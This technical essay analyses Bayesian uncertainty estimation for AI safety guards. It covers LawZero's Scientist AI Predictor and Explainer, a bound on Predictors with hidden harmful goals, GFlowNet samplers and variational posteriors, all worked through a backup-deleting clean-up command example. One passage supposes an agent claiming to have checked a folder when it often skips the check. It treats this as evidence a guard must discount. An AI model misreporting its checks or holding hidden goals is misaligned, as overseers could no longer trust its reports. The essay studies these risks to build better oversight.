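Suppose a company has records of 500 runs of a clean-up command. None destroyed any data, and none of the folders contained a link to another folder. The command might skip links, or it might follow them and delete whatever it finds. Both explanations fit the records equally well, so if "follows links" had a prior probability of 0.2, its posterior probability is still 0.2 when an agent proposes to clean a folder with a link to the backups. The probability of harm is 0 if the command skips links and 1 if it follows them. One test run on a dummy folder containing a link would show which explanation is correct.

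A one-layer predictor trained on the same records has an input that is 1 if the folder contains a link and 0 otherwise. This input was 0 in every record, so the data carry no information about its weight $w$, and the posterior for $w$ is just the prior. Suppose the other inputs give a logit of −4 (a harm probability of 0.018) and the prior for $w$ is a Gaussian centred on zero. The average harm probability for the new folder is about 0.03 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and about 0.35 if it is 10. At a threshold of 0.05, the guard with the narrower prior allows the command and the guard with the wider prior blocks it, and the records give no evidence about which standard deviation is right.

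The main objection to priors over weights is that it is hard to argue about how wide the prior should be for a weight deep inside a network. It is much easier to argue sensibly about whether clean-up commands follow links, and people can read the manual to check.

A deep ensemble has a related problem. If each member starts from random weights, training leaves $w$ at its starting value, so the members' disagreement about the new folder reflects the initialization. If training also uses weight decay, which shrinks unused weights towards zero, the members will all predict that the link makes no difference.

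### Scores that answer different questions

Suppose instead that the records cover many thousands of folders with similar listings, and that one in twenty turned out to be a link to backups that the command then wiped. Every member of a well-trained ensemble will learn to return about 0.05 for such a folder, so the ensemble's variance is close to zero and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. A sampler of explanations for the same folder would return "temporary files" in about nineteen draws out of twenty and "link to the backups" in the remaining one. The variance across these draws is 0.0475, all of it epistemic.

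Both variances are right. The ensemble's variance measures how precisely the training records determine the rate of harm among folders that look like this one, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to collect more records. The sampler's variance measures uncertainty about what is in this particular folder, and a guard needs it to decide whether to look inside.

Ensembles and Laplace approximations usually represent uncertainty over predictors, so their disagreement scores are not directly comparable with those from a method that samples explanations. A threshold tuned on one kind of score shouldn't carry over to the other. A fairer comparison checks each method's averaged harm probabilities against the outcomes of the same actions.

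### The Predictor and the Explainer

LawZero's Scientist AI is the fullest proposal for a guard based on explanations. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and context and returns the probability that the statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. A language model instead gives probabilities for which words come next in a text.

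Bengio and colleagues treat each valid statement as a true-or-false variable. Their hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and the intended prior favours short programs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a training objective whose global minimum is the Bayesian predictor. A network trained on this objective therefore learns to output posterior probabilities without listing the causal models.

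The Explainer is a second trained model, which acts as an amortized sampler. Given a query, it proposes a small set of unobserved statements that may bear on the answer, sometimes arranged in a chain or a graph. The Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system samples truth values $z$ from these. It then puts the original question again with $z$ added to the context, and averages the answers over $K$ rounds:

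$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z^{(k)})$$

For the clean-up command, the Explainer might propose "the folder is a link to the backups". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.05, and gives harm a probability of 0.90 if the statement is true and 0.016 if it is false. With enough rounds, the average approaches 0.060.

If the Predictor were perfectly coherent, the Explainer's choice of statements wouldn't matter, because averaging over any statement would return the same number. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a separate source of truth. But they don't expect a real Predictor to be perfectly coherent. Its quick guess about the command might be 0.02, rising to 0.060 only once the possibility of a link is spelled out. They compare this to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in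 a conjecture than a first impression does.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the same division of labour between a "generator" and an "estimator" in *The Scientist AI*. They argue that the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as a neutral estimator checks its output, much as a reader can check a proof from an unreliable source. This seems right for misleading arguments but less so for omissions. If the generator omits the link, the estimator has no argument to reject, and the system has to rely on the estimator's own guess.

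### Separating claims from facts

Most available training text is what people chose to write, and some of it is false. LawZero addresses this with contextualization, which rewrites the data before training. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven statements remain as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If many more flat-Earth pages appeared online, a Predictor trained this way should learn more about the people who write them without necessarily assigning a higher probability to their claims.

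The distinction matters for a guard because agents also make claims. Suppose the agent writes, "I checked, and the folder holds only temporary files." A guard that treated this as fact would lower the probability of a link from 0.05 to zero. If the guard records only that the agent wrote the sentence, the update depends on how likely the agent is to write it when it is true and when it is false. Suppose those probabilities are 90% and 60%, because the agent often skips the check. The probability of a link then falls only to 0.034. If the agent would write the sentence whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 0.05.

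Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its unobserved statements. This trains the Predictor on questions of fact even in fields where almost all the data are claims. It might still learn to treat "X is true" as "people usually say X". Bengio and colleagues argue that facts explain many claims at once, so a model that uses them should fit the data more simply. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about the fact or the claim. They also plan to train the Predictor on contextualized data from the start instead of adapting an existing language model.

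The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm, and the missing details matter a lot for a guard. For example, a server log is the output of a program, so "the log shows no errors" is a fact, but "no data were lost" is only a hypothesis. If the contextualizer records the hypothesis instead of the fact, the Predictor can no longer learn that the log was broken.

### What the safety argument covers

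The central theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is about hidden goals. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no direct signal that favours dangerous ones. Now group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group at random initialization, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

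$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. These figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires its guard to make 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of dangerous Predictors would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

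Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. I put little weight on it because one wrong belief, such as that a certain style of reply is always supportive, could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

The accuracy claims are asymptotic. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of queries with more than a small error tends to zero. From this they derive that confident mistakes become rare. For a tolerance $\rho$, one such mistake is a prediction below $\rho/2$ where the posterior is above $\rho$. With $\rho=0.05$, that means scoring an action below 0.025 when its posterior is above 0.05. The result gives no rate at which these mistakes disappear, and after any finite amount of training they can remain on rare queries such as the clean-up command.

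Honest errors from too little data or computation fall outside the safety theorem. More computation can bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but it can't add evidence missing from the data. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the posterior underestimates the risk from links, a Predictor that matches it can let the command through without counting as dangerous.

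These errors determine whether a guard's uncertainty is usable. One mistaken approval can lead to the backups being wiped, even if no hidden goal is involved. A guard is also most valuable for unfamiliar actions, where data are scarcest and the posterior approximation has been tested least.

Nobody has published figures on how large these errors are. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no measurement of a Scientist AI Predictor. The experimental paper there tests whether existing language models detect disturbances to their internal activations. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating the components one at a time, at increasing scale. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans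 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### When the right explanation is missing

The theory behind the Scientist AI requires at least one of the hypotheses to be a correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out how much natural language, mathematics and computer code can express. With a narrower class of hypotheses, more data can make a guard more confident in a wrong answer.

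Suppose a guard's posterior covers only two hypotheses, that every run of a clean-up command has a 1% chance of destroying data or that every run has a 10% chance. In fact, the command always destroys data if the folder contains a link and never does otherwise, and 3% of folders contain one. After 1,000 runs with 30 losses, starting from equal priors, the posterior favours the 1% hypothesis by about 14 billion to one. The guard then assigns a harm probability of 0.01 to a folder with a link, where harm is certain, and shows almost no epistemic uncertainty. In general, with independent observations from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the smallest relative entropy from the truth, even if it is a poor one. An ensemble whose members all lack the relevant input would fail in the same way.

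A richer language makes such gaps less likely, but a prior that favours short explanations can nearly recreate them. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, an explanation 50 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1 against, and those odds don't change if the two agree on all past data. The Explainer also proposes only a few statements per query, so a guard considers far fewer explanations in practice than in the theory.

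Written explanations may also omit information that the network has learned but can't express in words, a difficulty known as eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose the Predictor has learned that certain odd patterns of file sizes tend to precede data loss, but has no statement that describes them. These patterns can still affect the harm probability, because the Predictor's input includes the whole context as well as the explanation. But the guard can't treat them as a separate hypothesis, so a rule based on the most alarming explanation would capture only their average effect. Bengio and colleagues reply that the stated explanations feed into the prediction and that training penalizes a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion, but they accept that this solves only part of the problem.

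### Beliefs outside the network

Papamarkou and colleagues would move the Bayesian reasoning to a controller, the software that decides which models and tools to call. It keeps probabilities for a few variables that matter to the task and treats each model's message as evidence about them. In their example of a coding assistant, the variable is whether a program will pass all its tests, and the evidence comes from agents such as a code generator and a safety checker. The controller makes another call only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

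For the clean-up command, the variable could be whether the folder is a link to the backups. Suppose the loss is 1 for blocking the command and 20 for losing data. Running the command has an expected loss of $20\times0.060=1.2$, so without further information the controller should block it, for a loss of 1. If it looks inside the folder first and blocks the command only if it finds the link, the expected loss is $0.05+20\times0.015=0.35$. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.65. The controller couldn't calculate this from the score of 0.060 alone.

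Papamarkou and colleagues also doubt that language models update their beliefs as Bayesians would. A Bayesian forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after the next piece of evidence, so if it expects its estimate of a risk to rise tomorrow, it should already have raised it today. They cite tests in which pretrained language models often violated conditions of this sort, and others in which approximate Bayesian neural networks failed to update properly. This is a good reason not to take a posterior directly from an existing language model, and LawZero could run the same tests on a trained Predictor.

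A controller avoids priors over weights but is more likely to be missing a hypothesis, because a developer chooses its variables in advance, whereas the Explainer is supposed to propose new statements for each query. The controller also needs estimates of how reliable each message is and whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker is nine times as likely to return "safe" for a harmless folder as for a link. One "safe" verdict lowers the probability of a link from 5% to 0.6%, and three independent ones lower it to 0.007%. If the three checkers run on the same underlying model and always agree, the correct figure is still 0.6%.

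Papamarkou and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1. A power of one third gives the correct answer here, but only because the three verdicts are exact copies. In practice the developer would have to estimate the overlap from measured outcomes.

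## Train a GFlowNet to sample explanations

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and samples it with probability proportional to a reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with drug discovery in mind. Chemists testing a batch of molecules want many different promising candidates, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the single one with the highest reward. A guardrail model likewise needs unlikely explanations as well as likely ones.

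### Building an explanation piece by piece

Construction starts from an empty object, the initial state $s_0$. Every later state is a partly built explanation, and every action adds one piece, such as a word to a sentence or an arrow to a causal graph. The sequence of states from $s_0$ to a finished explanation $x$ is a trajectory, $\tau$. The network supplies the forward policy $P_F(s'\mid s)$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$.

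The reward $R(x)$ is a positive number that the designer can compute for any finished explanation. *GFlowNet Foundations* proposes setting it to the prior times the likelihood, which makes the posterior the target distribution.

Two binary digits can encode the four explanations of the folder in the clean-up example. The first digit is 0 if the folder holds throwaway data and 1 if it holds something people may still need. The second digit picks between the two remaining options, so 00 stands for temporary files, 01 for cached downloads, 10 for old logs and 11 for the link to the backups. Each explanation has a prior of 0.25. If the file listing has likelihoods of 0.024, 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002 under the four explanations, prior times likelihood gives 0.0060, 0.0025, 0.0010 and 0.0005. Multiplying all four by 10,000 keeps their proportions and gives rewards of 60, 25, 10 and 5.

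The rewards add up to 100, and explanations that start with 0 account for 85 of that. The correct policy therefore chooses 0 first with probability 0.85. After a 0, it chooses 0 again with probability 60/85, or 0.71. After a 1, it chooses 0 with probability 10/15, or 0.67. It samples the link to the backups with probability $0.15\times 0.33=0.05$, which equals that explanation's posterior probability.

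A two-digit code can be built in only one order, but most explanations can be built in several. A causal graph with three arrows, added one at a time, can be built in six orders. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved that a sampler that ignores this produces each object with probability proportional to its reward times the number of orders in which it can be built. A graph with ten arrows can be built in 3,628,800 orders, so such a sampler would draw it 3,628,800 times as often as an equally plausible graph with one arrow.

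GFlowNets correct for this with a backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$, which gives the probability that $s$ was the state just before $s'$. It acts like a rule for taking a finished explanation apart, one piece at a time. The designer can train it or fix it in advance, for example by making every removable piece equally likely to be removed next. For the two-digit codes, $P_B$ is always 1 because each state has only one possible predecessor.

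A guard must also handle a new case for every action. The conditional GFlowNets of Bengio and colleagues allow for this by taking the case as an extra input and learning one policy for all cases.

### The trajectory balance loss

The usual training loss comes from Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. For a trajectory $\tau$ that passes through states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n=x$, it is

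$$\mathcal L(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

The product in the numerator is the probability that the forward policy takes this path, and the product in the denominator is the probability that the backward policy retraces it from $x$. $Z$ is a single trainable number that estimates the total reward of all explanations. In a conditional GFlowNet, $Z$ depends on the case.

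The flow can be pictured as water in pipes. $Z$ units enter at $s_0$, and the forward policy divides them at every junction. The numerator is the amount that flows along this path, and the denominator is the amount that should flow along it for $R(x)$ units to arrive at $x$. The loss is zero when the two amounts are equal.

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the sampler is exact, and the proof is short. Zero loss means that for every path to $x$,

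$$Z\,\prod_t P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=R(x)\,\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t).$$

Now add up both sides over all the paths that lead to $x$. On the left, the path probabilities add up to $P(x)$, the probability that the sampler produces $x$. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, because taking $x$ apart always ends at the empty object by one path or another. So $Z\,P(x)=R(x)$. Adding this up over all explanations shows that $Z$ is the total reward, and hence

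$$P(x)=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'}R(x')},$$

which is the posterior.

Earlier losses checked the balance more locally. Flow matching compares the flow into each state with the flow out of it, and detailed balance compares the forward and backward flows at each step. Both have the same exact solution, but the training signal from a reward at the end of a long construction has to propagate back one step at a time. Trajectory balance compares the whole path with its reward at once, and Whitammer and colleagues found that it converged faster and handled much longer sequences.

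### What a sampler doesn't draw, it doesn't learn

The theorem requires zero loss on all trajectories, but training computes the loss on only some of them. Suppose the policy for the folder chooses 0 first with probability 0.99 instead of 0.85, while its second step is correct and $Z$ is fixed at its true value of 100.

| Code | Explanation | Reward | Correct probability | Policy's probability | Loss |
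|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | temporary files | 60 | 0.60 | 0.699 | 0.02 |
| 01 | cached downloads | 25 | 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.02 |
| 10 | old logs | 10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 7.33 |
| 11 | link to the backups | 5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 7.33 |

The average loss over the four codes is about 3.7. The expected loss over the policy's own draws is only about 0.10, because 99% of them come from the top two rows. A batch of 32 draws has a 72% chance of containing no code that starts with 1, in which case its loss is 0.02.

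Training $Z$ along with the policy makes the problem harder to notice. If $Z$ falls to 85.9, both codes that start with 0 have zero loss. A policy that never chose 1, with $Z=85$, would have zero loss on everything it sampled.

The error is large enough to change the guard's decision. With this policy, the average harm probability is 0.016 instead of 0.060, so a guard with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the command. A guard that searches for the most alarming explanation would need about 900 draws from this policy to find the link with 95% probability, compared with 59 from a correct sampler.

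The remedy is off-policy training, which uses trajectories from sources other than the current policy. The balance condition has to hold on every trajectory, whatever process produced it, so the training trajectories can come from any policy that gives every trajectory a nonzero probability. Standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, such as PPO, mostly learn from the current policy's own samples.

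Tempering is the simplest way to get such trajectories. The trainer raises the policy's probabilities to a power below 1 and rescales them. Taking square roots (a temperature of 2) raises the chance of drawing 1 as the first digit from 1% to 9%, and the expected loss on the draws from 0.10 to 0.69. This flattens the distribution of training draws without changing the target. Raising the rewards to a power, however, changes the posterior that the network learns. Squaring the four rewards, for example, would reduce the link's share from 5% to 0.6%.

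A replay buffer stores explanations from earlier in training so that the network can train on them again and doesn't forget the rare ones. The buffer can also hold explanations that the sampler never found, because the backward policy can take apart any finished explanation to produce a training trajectory. Engineers who know one way a clean-up command can destroy backups could therefore add it to the buffer at the start of training.

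*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) gives a bound on the number of training samples required, which grows in proportion to the largest ratio between a trajectory's target probability and its probability under the training policy. In the example, that ratio is 15 when the trainer uses the policy's own draws and about 1.6 when the trainer tempers the first step. The theorem concerns a variant of the loss without the logarithm, so these ratios suggest that tempering reduces the number of samples required, but not by how much.

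Neither tempering nor replay solves the search problem. If an explanation requires five choices, each of which the policy makes 1% of the time, tempering raises its probability from one in ten billion to about one in 160,000. Replay helps only after someone or something has found the explanation. Later methods use a second network to steer training towards neglected cases, but they also need some information about where to search.

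### Chains of reasoning in language models

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) reports the experiments closest to LawZero's plans. It treats a question $X$ and its answer $Y$ as observed, and the chain of reasoning $Z$ between them as the hidden explanation. (Here $Z$ is a text, not the total reward above.) The reward is the probability that a language model gives to the three texts in sequence, $p(XZY)$, so the target is the model's own posterior over chains of reasoning.

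The sampler starts as a copy of the same language model, and training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The sampler generates each explanation one word at a time. Its loss is a version of trajectory balance that also compares parts of a trajectory. Each training batch mixes samples from the current policy with samples drawn at a different temperature and samples replayed from earlier in training.

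Hu and colleagues first compared GFlowNet training with reward maximization by prompting GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for random whole numbers from 0 to 100. The model produced some numbers far more often than others. PPO, which maximizes reward, trained it to produce valid numbers but left this imbalance in place, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence from the uniform distribution (the relative entropy of earlier sections) from 3.37 to about 0.0001. A test with 101 known answers is easy, but it confirms that the loss can reshape a large language model's distribution when exploration isn't a problem.

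In the infilling task, the model read the first three sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story and wrote the fourth. Ordinary left-to-right generation can't take the ending into account. Hu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. The BERTScore similarity between the generated and original sentences was 0.18 after GFlowNet training, 0.09 after supervised fine-tuning on the same stories, and 0.08 with prompting alone.

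In one task, GPT-J classified sentences from movie reviews as objective or subjective. For each sentence, the sampler wrote ten rationales, GPT-J answered once after each, and the majority answer became the prediction. The gain depended heavily on how many labelled examples were available.

| Labelled examples | Supervised fine-tuning | GFlowNet | GFlowNet, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.3% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
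| 20 | 69.1% | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 87.7% | 89.9% |

The advantage was gone with 50 examples. But a guard usually has little data on its most important cases, so the upper rows are probably the relevant ones.

The largest gains came in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with answers, plus 50 worked solutions in the replay buffer. On problems with four numbers, the GFlowNet-trained model solved 75%, against 20% for supervised fine-tuning and 14% for PPO. On problems with five numbers, a length that never occurred in training, it solved 41%, against 13% for supervised fine-tuning and 6% for PPO. PPO found reasoning chains that earned high rewards but didn't use the calculator correctly.

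These results measure accuracy, similarity or diversity, but not calibration. Hu and colleagues state that their method improves inference without improving the language model's knowledge, so miscalibration remains. They mention estimating epistemic uncertainty as a possible use of the samples but don't test it. The voting scheme would need to change for a guard, because ten votes can only express probabilities in steps of 0.1. Averaging the model's probability of harm over the sampled explanations would avoid that.

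In the classification and arithmetic tasks, the sampler sees only the question, and training rewards it for chains that lead to the known answer. Hu and colleagues justify this by noting that each question has a single correct answer. But a risky action may end in harm on one occasion and not on the next, so a guard's training shouldn't reward explanations for leading to the observed outcome. The guard could instead let $Y$ be the evidence it already has, such as the file listing, and then compute the harm probability from each explanation.

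### Graphs, grammars and trees

Causal graphs suit a GFlowNet because it can build them one arrow at a time. It may not add an arrow that would close a loop. According to Bengio and colleagues, Deleu and colleagues (2022) used this scheme to approximate the posterior over graphs from both passive observations and experiments, and the results compared favourably with MCMC and variational methods.

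When graphs have few variables, a computer can score every possible graph and compare the sampler's frequencies with the exact posterior. Five variables allow only 29,281 loop-free graphs, but eleven allow about $3\times10^{22}$, so any check at that size has to be indirect. A match with the exact posterior is stronger evidence of good sampling than any accuracy score, but it isn't evidence of calibration, because the prior or the likelihood may be wrong.

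The reward is fixed in these experiments. *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) trains the sampler together with the model that supplies its reward. One application is grammar induction, where the data are sentences and the explanation of each sentence is a tree of its grammatical structure. The algorithm alternates between an E-step, which trains the GFlowNet to sample trees in proportion to the current grammar's prior times likelihood, and an M-step, which adjusts the grammar to make the sampled trees and their sentences more probable.

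Researchers usually keep such problems tractable by assuming that the parts of an explanation are independent. Hu and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using points that belong to clusters and, within each cluster, to one of four "petals". A point halfway between two clusters may be in the right petal of the left cluster or the left petal of the right one. If both are equally likely, an approximation that treats cluster and petal as independent gives half its probability to impossible combinations. In their test, this approximation failed to find the true cluster centres. A GFlowNet can represent the dependence because it chooses the petal after the cluster.

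Missing an explanation does more harm when the grammar and the sampler are trained together, because the grammar learns from the sampler's draws. If the sampler misses one kind of tree, the M-step makes the grammar fit the remaining kinds better, which further lowers the reward of the missing kind. Hu and colleagues therefore update the grammar only when the GFlowNet's average loss is below a threshold. They also add a "sleep phase", in which they sample an explanation from the current model, generate data from it, and train the sampler to recover the explanation from that data. For a guard, this would mean simulating folders that link to backups and training the sampler on their listings. The sleep phase forces the sampler to cover rare explanations, provided the simulated listings look like real ones.

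The evidence from grammars shows how well the combined model fits language. It provides little evidence about whether trees given a probability of 0.05 are correct one time in twenty, partly because nobody observes the true tree of a sentence the way a company observes a lost backup.

The same construction works for hypotheses that make predictions directly. Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) have applied GFlowNets to decision trees, which grow one split at a time. GFlowOut samples dropout masks, which list the units to switch off in a neural network. Each mask produces a slightly different predictor, so disagreement among masks can measure epistemic uncertainty. As with an ensemble, this is uncertainty over predictions, not over what a particular folder contains.

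### From a small loss to a good sampler

Real training never reaches zero loss, so the exact theorem doesn't strictly apply to any trained GFlowNet. The 2025 paper *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* partly addresses this by proving that the trajectory balance loss gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the sampler and its target, so reducing the loss brings the sampler closer to the target.

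A simple case makes the connection plausible. Suppose $Z$ has its true value and each object has one path. The logarithm inside the loss is then $\log\,(P(x)/\text{posterior}(x))$, and its average over the sampler's own draws is the KL divergence. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so the divergence is at most the square root of the expected loss. For the faulty folder policy the divergence is 0.12 and the square root is 0.31. (Variational methods minimize this same divergence directly.)

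A small KL divergence in this direction is weak evidence that a sampler is good enough for a guard, because a sampler that omits the link to the backups but is otherwise perfect has a divergence of only 0.05 from the posterior.

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, bound the total variation distance instead. If the loss is at most $c^2$ on every trajectory, the distance is at most

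$$1-e^{-2c}.$$

Keeping the error below the folder's margin of 0.01 would require a loss below about 0.000025 on every trajectory. With detailed balance or flow matching, the exponent also includes the length of the longest trajectory, so long explanations would need an even smaller loss at each step. Nobody can check every trajectory of a large problem, and the sample-based version of the bound needs draws from both the true posterior and the sampler.

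Lei and colleagues also show that a nearly correct sampler can have a very large loss. For example, a sampler might learn all but one of a tree's 6,561 equally good leaves and reach the remaining leaf a million times too rarely. Its total variation distance from the target distribution is then about 0.00015, but its loss on that leaf is 191. When training reaches that leaf, the large update can damage what the network has already learned.

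Practitioners often clip such spikes. Lei and colleagues instead add an equal amount of "reference flow" to both sides of the balance when the loss on a trajectory exceeds a limit. In the folder example, adding 5 units to the trajectory for the link changes the ratio from 0.33/5 to 5.33/10 and reduces the loss from 7.33 to 0.40. The added flow weakens the guarantee by a factor that grows with the ratio of total added flow to true total reward. A guard's developer should be wary of this trade-off because the spikes come from explanations that the sampler produces too rarely.

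In a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side, the summed absolute error (at most 2) was 1.88 for plain trajectory balance, 0.67 for detailed balance and 0.66 for the stabilized method. Part of the remaining error comes from estimating the probabilities of about a million cells from 100,000 draws. But trajectory balance essentially failed while the other two losses did far better, so its popularity doesn't justify using it without comparing it to alternatives.

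Sometimes the network can't represent the right policy. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) gives an example of a small graph where common graph networks can't distinguish between two possible new arrows. The sampler then has to choose each with probability 0.5, whatever the rewards. If the posterior gave one arrow 0.95 and the other 0.05, the sampler couldn't learn this however long it trained. In another example, two neighbouring states required very different actions, and a standard network took about a hundred times as many training steps to tell them apart as the paper's alternative did.

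Their alternative gives the sampler a memory of the path it took, so it can choose differently in two states that look alike. They measured fit by total variation distance, averaged over subsets of objects small enough to compute it. The memory reduced this distance from 0.243 to 0.055 on synthetic sequences of 32 symbols, but only from 0.165 to 0.135 and from 0.175 to 0.130 on two DNA design tasks. Errors of that size could move a harm probability across almost any useful threshold.

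### A faithful sample from the wrong posterior

A GFlowNet with zero loss on every trajectory exactly reproduces any mistakes in the prior and the likelihood. Suppose the likelihood model underestimates by a factor of five how often a link to backups produces such a file listing. The link's reward is then 1 instead of 5, a perfect sampler draws it 1% of the time, and the average harm probability is 0.025, so the guard allows the command. Diagnostics that compare the sampler with its reward cannot reveal this error.

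Language models are a convenient but questionable source of rewards. Hu, Jain and colleagues use a reward that measures how probable a passage of text is, so an explanation that people seldom write down can receive a low reward even if it is often true. Their arithmetic results suggest that a flawed reward does less damage when the model samples from the whole distribution than when it maximizes the reward, because a single spurious chain of reasoning can't dominate the samples. However, the model still samples explanations in proportion to the flawed reward.

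Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *GFLOWPO*, which trains a GFlowNet to sample instructions for a language model. The reward was meant to be the prior of the instruction times the likelihood of the training answers. But the likelihood was only weakly related to accuracy on new questions, so they replaced it with the number of correct training answers. The resulting instructions averaged 78.7% on six text classification tasks, against 76.0% for the best competing method.

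The replacement improves accuracy but gives up the posterior. Suppose one instruction answers all 16 training questions correctly and another only 8. The count favours the first by 2 to 1, while a likelihood that gives each correct answer 0.9 and each wrong one 0.1 favours it by 43 million to 1. Both rewards rank the instructions in the same order, which is enough for picking the best one. But they express very different degrees of uncertainty, and a guard needs the correct one. Cho and colleagues report only accuracy, which can't show which reward gives the correct uncertainty.

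*Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru et al., 2025) studies how uncertainty in the reward affects a GFlowNet's actions. The researchers train several dozen GFlowNets, each on a reward estimated from a different part of the data, and summarize each reward in a few numbers. They then fit a polynomial (the "polynomial chaos surrogate" of the title) that predicts from these numbers how likely the GFlowNet is to take each action. Evaluating the polynomial takes a fraction of a second, so they can estimate how 10,000 more GFlowNets would act without training them. The polynomial's coefficients also show which features of the reward influence which actions.

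In a chemistry task, the GFlowNet picked a catalyst, base, halide and additive for a reaction, with a reward from a model trained on 30% of 4,599 measured reactions. The choice of additive varied 2.5 times as much across retrained samplers as the choice of catalyst, which suggests that chemists should collect more data on additives first. In a causal-graph task, the data were measurements of 11 signalling proteins in 853 samples, and each GFlowNet's reward used 200 of those samples. The researchers examined 12 arrows in the graph, found that all of them varied greatly between samplers, and concluded that 200 observations aren't enough to determine the graph.

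The paper reports the polynomial's "calibration coverage", which is the share of other retrained GFlowNets whose action probabilities fall inside its predicted intervals. This measure does not use real outcomes. On the chemistry task, the 95% intervals covered 100%, 100%, 97% and 77% for the first to fourth choices. Elsewhere the paper gives the same four figures as the coverage of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, so it is unclear what they measure. On a small arithmetic reasoning task, the 95% intervals covered only 68%. The supplement by Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues adds a stricter test that compares whole distributions on the chemistry task, and the polynomial failed it in all 47 cases.

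In the causal-graph task, a posterior computed from 200 observations already accounts for the uncertainty of having only 200. Variation between subsets of the data is a useful check on that posterior, but adding it to the posterior's uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice. The posterior leaves out doubt about the form of the likelihood, which taking new subsets doesn't reveal.

A developer can represent some of this doubt by making the likelihood part of the explanation. In the folder example, a third digit could indicate which of two likelihood models applies, with equal priors on each. One model would give the link a reward of 5 and the other a reward of 1. The GFlowNet would then sample both versions, and the average harm probability would be 0.043. That is still below both the threshold of 0.05 and the correct value of 0.060, but the samples would show that the verdict depends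 on which likelihood model is right. Data from other folders could help decide between the two.

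## Train an amortized variational posterior

Variational inference approximates a posterior by optimization. The developer chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. In the amortized version, a trained network picks this member for each new case. The posterior can be over explanations, or over predictors such as the weights of a LoRA adapter. However, the usual measure of closeness hardly changes when the approximation misses a small dangerous mode.

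### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(h\mid D)$ be the approximation. Bayes' rule implies $P(D)=P(D,h)/P(h\mid D)$ for every hypothesis $h$, where $P(D,h)$ is prior times likelihood. Taking logarithms, inserting $q$ above and below, and averaging over hypotheses drawn from $q$ gives

$$\log P(D)=\mathbb E_{q}\left[\log\frac{P(D,h)}{q(h\mid D)}\right]+\mathbb E_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(h\mid D)}{P(h\mid D)}\right].$$

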